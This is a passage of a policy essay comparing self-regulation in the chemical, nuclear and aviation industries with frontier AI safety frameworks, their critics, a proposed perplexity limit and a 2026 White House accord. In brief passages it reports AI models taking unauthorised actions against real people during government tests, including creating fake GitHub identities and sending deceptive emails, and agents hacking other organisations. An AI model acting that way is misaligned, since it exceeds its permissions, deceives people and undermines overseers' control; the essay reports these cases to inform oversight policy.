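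Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had found the damage. Ellis himself describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

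The oil industry had no comparable body when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Its standards came largely from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also its main lobbyist. People in the industry told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The government had adopted many of them as regulations, so those regulations were weak too. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, wanted an equivalent of INPO for oil that was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling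 Safety*, 2010).

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe. It does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve technical data on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and they stay on the manufacturer's payroll. In the older form of this system, the FAA appointed individual engineers. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of authorised employees and chose its members, under the agency's supervision.

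In 2011, the oil spill commission praised the sharing of experts between Boeing and the FAA. It noted that the United States had 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. Accidents per flight thus became roughly 30 to 70 times rarer. These figures show that delegation was compatible with great progress in safety, but not that it caused the progress, because better engines, navigation and pilot training contributed.

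In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA received information about it in fragments.

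The US House transportation committee was harsher in its final report, published in September 2020. It found that Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had a conflict of interest. One of them had raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. His colleagues did not investigate properly, and nobody told the FAA about his concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

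A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary had found in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and that delegation was a valuable part of a system with an excellent safety record. This milder conclusion is compatible with the harsher findings, because a process can work for thousands of routine approvals and still fail when a company has a strong commercial reason to play down one problem.

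Congress kept delegation but made the authorised employees less dependent on their employer. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people a manufacturer selects, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the agency. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason as the FAA, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If it delegated, it would need enough experts of its own to notice when a company's account was incomplete.

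### The conditions, and how frontier AI compares

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Boeing and the FAA | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: about 180 members and many outsiders | Yes: 26 utilities | Yes | Yes, but more could enter |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes, and shared liability | Partly | Partly |
| Inspection by peers | No | Yes | No: by the company's own staff | Hardly any |
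| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Poor grades, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | The FAA can refuse approval or ground aircraft | Few |
| A regulator behind them | Yes, but with no role in the programme | Yes | Yes, but too dependent on Boeing's information | Weak |

Three cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since INPO had all five. But a shared reputation is not enough, because the chemical industry had one too. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing how people see the industry, without solving the underlying problem.

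Frontier AI's biggest advantage for self-regulation is its small number of companies. Six signed the White House accord of September 2026, and a group that small can notice when a member stops cooperating. But AI companies sell to the same customers all over the world, while American nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little. Ellis adds that the utilities used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. A user who loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another the same day, so one company's accident may increase its rivals' sales, unless it is bad enough to make the public or the government afraid of all AI companies.

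Secrecy makes peer inspection harder in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear engineer can spend two weeks at another utility's plant without learning anything that would hurt its business, but an AI researcher inside a competitor's laboratory might learn how to train a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but those models were already available to the public. The evaluators the two companies agreed to admit in September 2026 are supposed to be independent of both. This protects secrets better, but it gives up some of the recent hands-on experience that makes INPO's visiting engineers hard to fool.

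The largest gap that governments and companies could close fairly quickly is in sanctions. A reactor needs a licence and insurance, so a utility that defied INPO could lose its business. American developers need neither a licence nor insurance to train a frontier model. If a developer ignored an evaluator's warning, the evaluator could at most tell the public, and only if its contract allowed that. Trout proposes a mutual insurer that all frontier developers would have to join. This would recreate part of the nuclear arrangement, because each developer would pay for the others' carelessness.

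### What AI cannot copy

INPO's inspectors can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one because nuclear engineers largely agree about what a safe plant looks like. They can also compare a plant with dozens of similar ones. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how to show that a powerful model is safe, so inspectors from a rival laboratory might share the developer's blind spots and approve tests that measure the wrong thing. Peer review could still catch carelessness, such as poor security or safeguards that someone forgot to switch on.

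The older industries also learned from disasters that they survived. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, Three Mile Island to INPO, and the 737 MAX crashes to a stricter law on delegation. Frontier AI has had warnings too, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but only over a short period and involving models that developers soon replaced. Waiting for a first catastrophe before reforming is much riskier if that catastrophe could kill millions of people.

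A short record also makes it difficult to tell whether self-regulation is working. Researchers discovered the weakness of Responsible Care because the law required thousands of plants, members and non-members alike, to report their emissions every year in the same format. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of them because it has few companies to compare, no agreed measure of safety, and no long public register of accidents and near misses. A legal duty to report incidents would begin to provide the data that both defenders and critics of self-regulation need.

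## How public criticism of commitments produces knowledge

Since 2023 many AI developers have published safety frameworks that anyone can read, compare and criticise, though developers file nothing like the chemical industry's emissions reports. Christiano thought this was one of the main benefits of such policies. In his 2023 defence of them, he said he was excited to see criticism of the concrete ways they fail to manage risk. Such criticism could push developers to do better and help convince policymakers that the law should require more than the companies had offered.

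When the process works, it goes like this:

1. A developer publishes a specific promise.
2. Outsiders compare it with rivals' promises and with established risk management in other dangerous industries.
3. They name a concrete failure, such as a threshold that nobody could measure.
4. The developer revises the promise, defends it or refuses to change it, in public.
5. Legislators learn which precautions companies can manage and which ones no company has offered.

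Public criticism produces more knowledge when the promise is specific. Critics can say little about a promise merely to take safety seriously, except that it is vague. But if a company promises not to store a model that passes a certain biology test until it can prevent terrorists from stealing the weights, critics can ask whether it chose the right test, whether it set the pass mark too high and whether its rivals promise more.

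Christiano did this himself with Anthropic's first policy. He liked that Anthropic had named the test results that would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards. But he thought the tests were very rough, and that outsiders would need audits and staged attacks before they could trust the company's security. He also noticed that Anthropic needed only to get its board's approval and publish the new version to change the policy, and he wanted effective independent oversight instead. This weakness mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without needing any outsider's consent.

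### METR's second thoughts

The clearest case of criticism changing a document is METR's 2023 text on responsible scaling policies. A forum copy, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, preserves the original wording. METR called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. It wanted to help companies adopt versions that were not unduly burdensome and did not prevent development when it was safe. A busy legislator could have concluded from this that the companies were already managing the risk.

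Readers' worries about this led METR to revise the passage a month later and add its warning that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. In the new version, METR claimed only that good policies would significantly reduce the risk compared with "business as usual" if widely adopted, and explained that it had designed them as a first step for companies, not for policymakers. A footnote gives the date and reason for the edit and links to the old version, so anyone can see what the criticism changed.

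METR could make the edit easily because it changed a description and gave up nothing. Still, anyone who now cites METR as a reason to leave safety to the companies has to ignore what METR wrote.

### Campos's critique and the replies

Siméon Campos, who was then working on AI standards at European and international bodies, wanted a much stronger disclaimer. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, he proposed renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments". He wanted each one to begin with a statement that nobody could show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. Karnofsky later pointed him to METR's edits as a move in this direction, though Anthropic kept the name Responsible Scaling Policy.

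Campos objected mainly to the policies' content. In standard risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces the ones that are too large, and reports the results to the people exposed. The early responsible scaling policies skipped the first steps and began with tests for a few dangerous capabilities.

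Without a stated limit on the risk itself, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Anthropic wrote that a model at a level it called ASL-3 was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether this meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, since the first two would be alarming. METR had suggested a threshold at which a model could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of a bioweapons specialist. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10 percent of them.

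Campos also complained that the policies included no systematic search for dangers missing from the list, even though nuclear accidents have often surprised engineers. He thought the escape clause for companies with careless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", made the commitments worthless because every developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power.

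His own figures were weak because they came from an informal survey of people he knew. He reported that these forecasters and researchers put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, up to 5 percent. He seems to have recognised the problem, because he proposed that an independent body select a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate such risks and publish its methods. The panel could estimate, for instance, how likely a particular government was to steal the model within a year.

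One reader replied that everyone agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that nearly the whole essay addressed this point. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them made better regulation easier later. He expected many more opportunities to revise the law as AI became economically important, and suspected that Campos expected dangerous AI to arrive too soon for that. An Anthropic researcher argued similarly in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas good responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal and basically a necessary first step.

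This is a fair reply to the claim that the policies are worthless, but a weaker reply to the claim that they lack essential parts, because omissions in a first draft matter a great deal if legislators are going to build on it.

Campos and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether the drafts would improve. Campos wanted evidence that any industry had raised its ambitions within five years, and pointed out that aviation had needed decades and many crashes to do so. Karnofsky thought individual companies revise their policies faster and more often than industries revise their standards.

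### Two attempts to grade the companies

Campos later helped turn his complaint into a measurement at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each of the 780 scores, they published the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that considers a score unfair can therefore identify the passage or reasoning it disputes.

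Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These numbers look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company had yet tried to meet. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. The researchers call this score the peer ceiling, and it is a more informative benchmark than the full standard.

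| Area | What it covers | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | Finding risks and working out how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Legislators need this kind of knowledge. In governance, good ideas already exist, but few companies have adopted them. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly external audits. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy. Yet the median company scored zero for having such an executive. A law could require all of these measures now without requiring anything new. In risk analysis, even the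 best companies do badly, so a law that required precise risk limits would depend on research that nobody has finished.

The scores also support Campos's 2023 complaints. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Nine of the 12 scored zero for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three at most 10 percent. An early version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, but OpenAI later dropped it. Campos is one of the researchers and helped write the risk-management model from which they took their criteria, so the scores aren't independent confirmation. But the researchers published their quotations, so a sceptic can check their work.

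SaferAI graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easy for a company to promise safeguards for dangerous models it is unlikely to build. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. It graded the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.

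Comparing versions of a company's policy proved as useful as comparing companies. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that committed it to letting outside experts attack its safeguards and set specific capability thresholds. By August, the final version had dropped both and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft. Google DeepMind had defined one danger as AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Its next version referred only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to test.

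The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader but less detailed. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including frameworks, test scores, incidents, whistleblowing and military work. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

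The two ratings sometimes disagree. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more definite commitments, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead based on wider evidence. When the two agree on frameworks, their agreement is weaker evidence because the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. One of the institute's indicators also records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a careful company could reject that proposal.

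The index helps settle the argument between Campos and Karnofsky. Karnofsky was right that companies would revise their policies quickly, and the leading ones have published more detailed frameworks. But, much as Campos feared, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, the promises that could cost a company most.

### One limit, two ways of counting

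In November 2026, David Manheim, who writes about AI policy, took less than a day to find a problem with Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on perplexity. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Manheim objected that OpenAI and Anthropic count text differently, so the same number would mean different things for the two companies.

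A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a confident correct prediction has a small loss. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token.

Suppose one model treats "unlikely" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8. Another splits it into "un" and "likely" and gives the parts probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/8. Both models predicted the word equally well and have a total loss of 2.08, but the second model's average loss per token is only 1.04 because the total is divided by two tokens.

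The same thing can happen over a whole text. These figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 980 | 980 |
| Tokens | 1,400 | 1,750 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Characters | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Loss per character | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Only Model B seems to have crossed the limit of 0.68 per token, although the two models predict the text equally well. Manheim says Anthropic is in Model B's position because it uses many more tokens per word.

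The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on how a company splits the text, such as the number of characters or bytes (the units computers use to store characters). All companies would also have to use the same text. Both models then score 0.14.

The limit of 0.68 per token has to be converted too, and choosing which model's tokens to use is no longer a purely technical decision. If the negotiators meant Model A's tokens, the limit is a total loss of 952, or 0.136 per character, and neither model has crossed it. If they meant Model B's, the limit is 1,190, or 0.17 per character, and both models crossed it some time ago.

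Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to such objections that the company was not yet making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They had a point, since Pachocki had written of "perplexity and other measurements". The problem was also already known. Lambert's technical notes, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, list it as a standard weakness of the measure. Manheim's complaint was about fairness. A company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version would count against them.

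Other objections will be harder to meet. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices for years, commented under Manheim's post that a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity on purpose without losing much useful ability. He added that a limit on pretraining would leave the later stages of training unrestricted, and that companies would keep accumulating research progress while they waited. He preferred limits on computing power or mandatory delays before release. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

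*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds that a more accurate model can still get a worse (higher) score if it is very confident when it is wrong. Counting characters fixes none of this. But within hours of the proposal, anyone following the discussion could tell which problem had a simple solution and which ones might make the idea unworkable.

### The danger of false reassurance

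Some critics think published policies do harm even when outsiders criticise them well, because they make policymakers feel that someone has dealt with the danger. Campos expected that legislators would struggle to tell an ambitious policy from a weak one, since the difference lies in details that nobody has quantified, and that companies would then promote the weak version as proof that safety need not slow them down. Another participant feared that promoters described strong policies to safety researchers while the companies wrote weak ones. Christiano accepted part of the objection, writing that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name if it gave people a false sense of security.

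Ratings can add to the problem because one company always ranks first, and a C+ looks respectable beside three failing grades even if every company is far from safe. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are small for the largest risks.

Showing that false reassurance has done damage would require finding legislators who dropped or weakened a bill because companies already had policies. California provides some evidence against such damage. A state senator was already discussing responsible scaling in a press release in 2023, and the state has since required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so the idea evidently did not persuade its legislators that they could leave the matter alone. But we can't tell from one state what happened elsewhere. Axios' *AI companies retreat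 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Any government that held back because companies had promised to pause now has less reason to wait.

Criticism can correct a false impression only if it reaches the people who heard the promise. Few legislators will read SaferAI's explanations of its scores, which run to more than 100,000 words. Letter grades are cruder but reach more people. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria so that governments, academics and civil society can judge the frameworks for themselves.

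### What critics have changed

Critics can point out that a company has not published a safety framework, but they cannot check its contents for mistakes until it does. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Inflection, still had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

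Companies that disclose more also give their critics more to attack. OpenAI was the only company in the 2026 index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute advised it to evaluate the risks before such use. The advice was sound, but companies that disclosed nothing escaped this criticism. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause, while xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments in 2025 without clear justification. Yet one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

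Raters can reduce this penalty by treating silence as a failure, as SaferAI does and as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the White House commitments. Ratings can also draw out new information. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. But companies can stop cooperating. Five of the nine answered in 2026, and xAI, which had answered before, did not.

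Companies can also ignore the criticism. Campos asked for measurable risk limits in 2023, SaferAI found almost none in 2025, and the institute's reviewers still found few in 2026. Nobody knows how to calculate such limits well, which partly excuses the companies, but they have less excuse for failing to appoint a risk executive or set up an internal audit, which banks have long had. Seven of the 12 companies SaferAI assessed scored zero on internal audits.

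Public pressure has occasionally changed an expensive decision. After its employees protested against a military project in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford recounts this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* and concludes that public pressure depends on continued attention from governments and the public.

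The recent improvements in frameworks are harder to attribute to critics. Google DeepMind, for example, has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework. But the leading companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, and might have done so even if no one had rated them. Companies rarely explain such changes. If they listed each change and the reason for it, as SaferAI recommends, outsiders could at least see which criticisms a company claimed to have addressed.

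The influence of public criticism on law is plausible but hard to prove. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This may mean that the critics persuaded the people who wrote the code, or only that both groups started from the same older standards of risk management. Courts could also use the critics' comparisons of companies. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. After an accident, a developer with no such procedure would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it to have one.

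## The case for self-regulation and the White House accord of 2026

Even people who agree that the companies' safety frameworks are weak can doubt that a government would write better rules. The Trump administration has largely acted on that doubt. In the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president declared that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accord he signed with six AI companies in September takes the same approach. Some of the arguments for this approach are strong, but several also count against voluntary arrangements.

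### What companies know and governments don't

Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, has warned that nobody in government can get AI oversight right and said he would much rather have the companies define reasonable boundaries. Developers do know more than governments, because they see failed experiments that nobody publishes and use their models for months before anyone else. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* similarly concludes that governments should let industries define their own best practices.

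Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, answered Schmidt in 2023 in an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank. He conceded that AI could outstrip the government's expertise and legal authority. But he thought only enforceable rules could keep the companies' race from becoming reckless, so he wanted the government to acquire the expertise and authority it lacked.

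Britain has shown that a government can test frontier AI models without building one itself. During tests in July 2026, its AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The institute needed skilled staff and access to the models to detect these actions.

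The companies' knowledge also has large gaps. Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that companies discovered nearly all of the year's cases of misbehaving agents after the fact. Even perfect technical knowledge would not entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should face.

Governments can use AI companies' knowledge without leaving the companies in charge. At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards can be enforced.

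Defenders of self-regulation also argue that fixed rules become outdated too quickly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told lawmakers in 2025 that by the time heavy-handed regulators "even figure out what's going on, it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*.

Wheeler agrees that existing rules are not agile enough, and concludes that the government needs more agile ones. But an agency that can change its requirements quickly has a lot of discretion, and companies are less certain what it will demand next year.

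Voluntary promises also become outdated. The White House commitments of 2023 included no promise to stop a developer's own models from hacking other organisations, and such hacking became the industry's most embarrassing problem three years later. Companies can update a promise much faster than Congress can amend a law, but they can weaken it just as fast, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

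### Who gains from regulation

Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies. A $10 million certification would take 0.1 percent of yearly revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at a company with $20 million. TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections for a heavy certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Ferguson has similarly warned of "moat digging" by AI companies that ask for regulation.

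The objection is weaker for a rule that applies only at the frontier, partly for a reason Ferguson himself has given. In August 2026 he called competition among the developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and saw the biggest competitive risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A newcomer already needs billions of dollars for those things to train a frontier model, so a few million more for audits would rarely decide whether it can compete.

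Self-regulation can favour incumbents too. The libertarian Cato Institute, which on the whole welcomes the September accord, admits that smaller companies were not included and so had no say in standards that may eventually govern them.

The companies might also capture the regulator, so that it serves the businesses it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of trying to do this by spreading fear. The risk is real, and the FAA's dependence on Boeing shows how it can develop without anyone intending it.

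Wheeler answers in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself." Google, Amazon and Meta all donate to Brookings, so he is criticising some of its funders. Companies that capture a regulator gain control over their own oversight, but under self-regulation they have that control from the start. This argument is hard to rebut on safety but weaker on competition, because a captured regulator can legally shut a rival out of the market, which a group of companies acting alone usually can't. Publishing the rules and letting courts review the regulator's decisions would reduce that danger.

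### China, and standards set too early

The administration's most political argument is that strict rules could hand the lead in AI to China. On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of his executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of "that lead". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that he reportedly changed his mind after Sacks raised concerns.

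The strength of this argument depends on which rule is proposed. A year's wait for a licence could use up a lead of several months. A requirement to protect model weights from theft might slow American developers slightly, but it would also stop a foreign intelligence service from erasing their lead overnight. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China should therefore want strict security rules even while opposing licensing.

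Early rules might also lock in a bad standard. If a 2023 law had prescribed particular tests for biological weapons, for example, developers might still have to run them after researchers had found better tests. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but not a reason to avoid requiring developers to report incidents or admit an auditor, since neither duty depends on which test is best.

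Voluntary standards can also become binding in effect. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might treat the September accord as the industry's normal practice, and so as something close to law. Standards that six companies agreed on with the president would then bind developers who had no part in them, without a vote in Congress.

### What six companies promised

Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the accord, officially titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. Trump published it on Truth Social, his social network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the wording.

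CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates for the accord's four undertakings.

| Undertaking | Date set on 3 December | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Rarely: an incident does not prove that the controls were poor |
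| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds | 31 December 2026 | If no team exists, perhaps; if the team is weak, hardly |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives the reports | First review by 31 January 2027, which the companies "will aim to" hold | Yes, if the company has to announce the meeting |

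The order of these dates is odd, because an auditor hired by 31 December may start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The board committee is due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so its first meeting may have little to examine. The dates still improve on the accord, because by February 2027 outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board has met. Nobody can yet say how well the companies keep to the schedule, since the first deadline is at the end of December.

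The third undertaking is the most valuable, and commentators disagree about how far it goes. Sanger writes that the companies went further than the 2023 pledges by committing to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The wording quoted by The Tribune commits a company only to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator for independent assessments, which might mean evaluators working permanently in its offices or visiting twice a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised permanent access earlier in September, but the other four signatories could comply with the accord while giving much less access.

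Sanger compares the idea to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, but the agency selects its own inspectors, whereas each AI company picks its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees letting companies choose as an advantage, because a government could be slow or arbitrary in licensing auditors. The institute expects auditors to be specialised and highly technical, and thinks their work would help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that followed good practice but still had an accident.

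Good auditors would make the audits useful, but the accord sets no criteria for who can be an auditor, and a company that dislikes a critical report can hire someone else the following year. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies did not commit to publishing the findings. A legislator or a buyer of AI software may therefore learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditor found.

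### What the accord leaves open

The accord contains no penalties. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compares it with the security agreements his team used to write with companies, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. He finds a firm "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

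He is a little too harsh, because the text ends by saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But a commitment to vague things is still hard to enforce. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, noted that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler similarly criticizes the companies' freedom to set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

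The Cato Institute, from the other side of the debate, asks who decides whether controls are robust, whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, and what happens if a new frontier developer never signs. Nobody has answered these questions publicly. The signatories also left out any limit on the pace of development, although Amodei had called for such a limit two weeks earlier and Altman and Musk had backed him.

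Companies still have reasons to keep their word. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on responsible AI policy at Google, gives two in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The first is that people are sceptical of AI, so companies need trust to win customers. The second is that many employees have seen models more advanced than the public ones and are sincerely worried. Those motives existed before the accord and did not prevent the summer's incidents.

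Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. The administration followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked. Buchanan thinks the federal government will have to act again because the models have become so much more capable.

### When a broken promise is deception

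A voluntary promise can gain some legal force when a company makes it publicly. The FTC Act bans deceptive trade practices, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as one. Mehta considers this the main way to enforce the accord, and the Cato Institute relies on it when describing the arrangement as self-regulation with teeth.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, the agency has to show three things:

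1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. Customers who acted reasonably could have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning it was likely to affect what customers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. Suppose a developer tells hospitals in February 2027 that it complies with the accord, but it has never hired an auditor. The FTC would have a strong case because the statement is false, a hospital could reasonably believe it, and a hospital might well choose a different supplier if it knew the truth.

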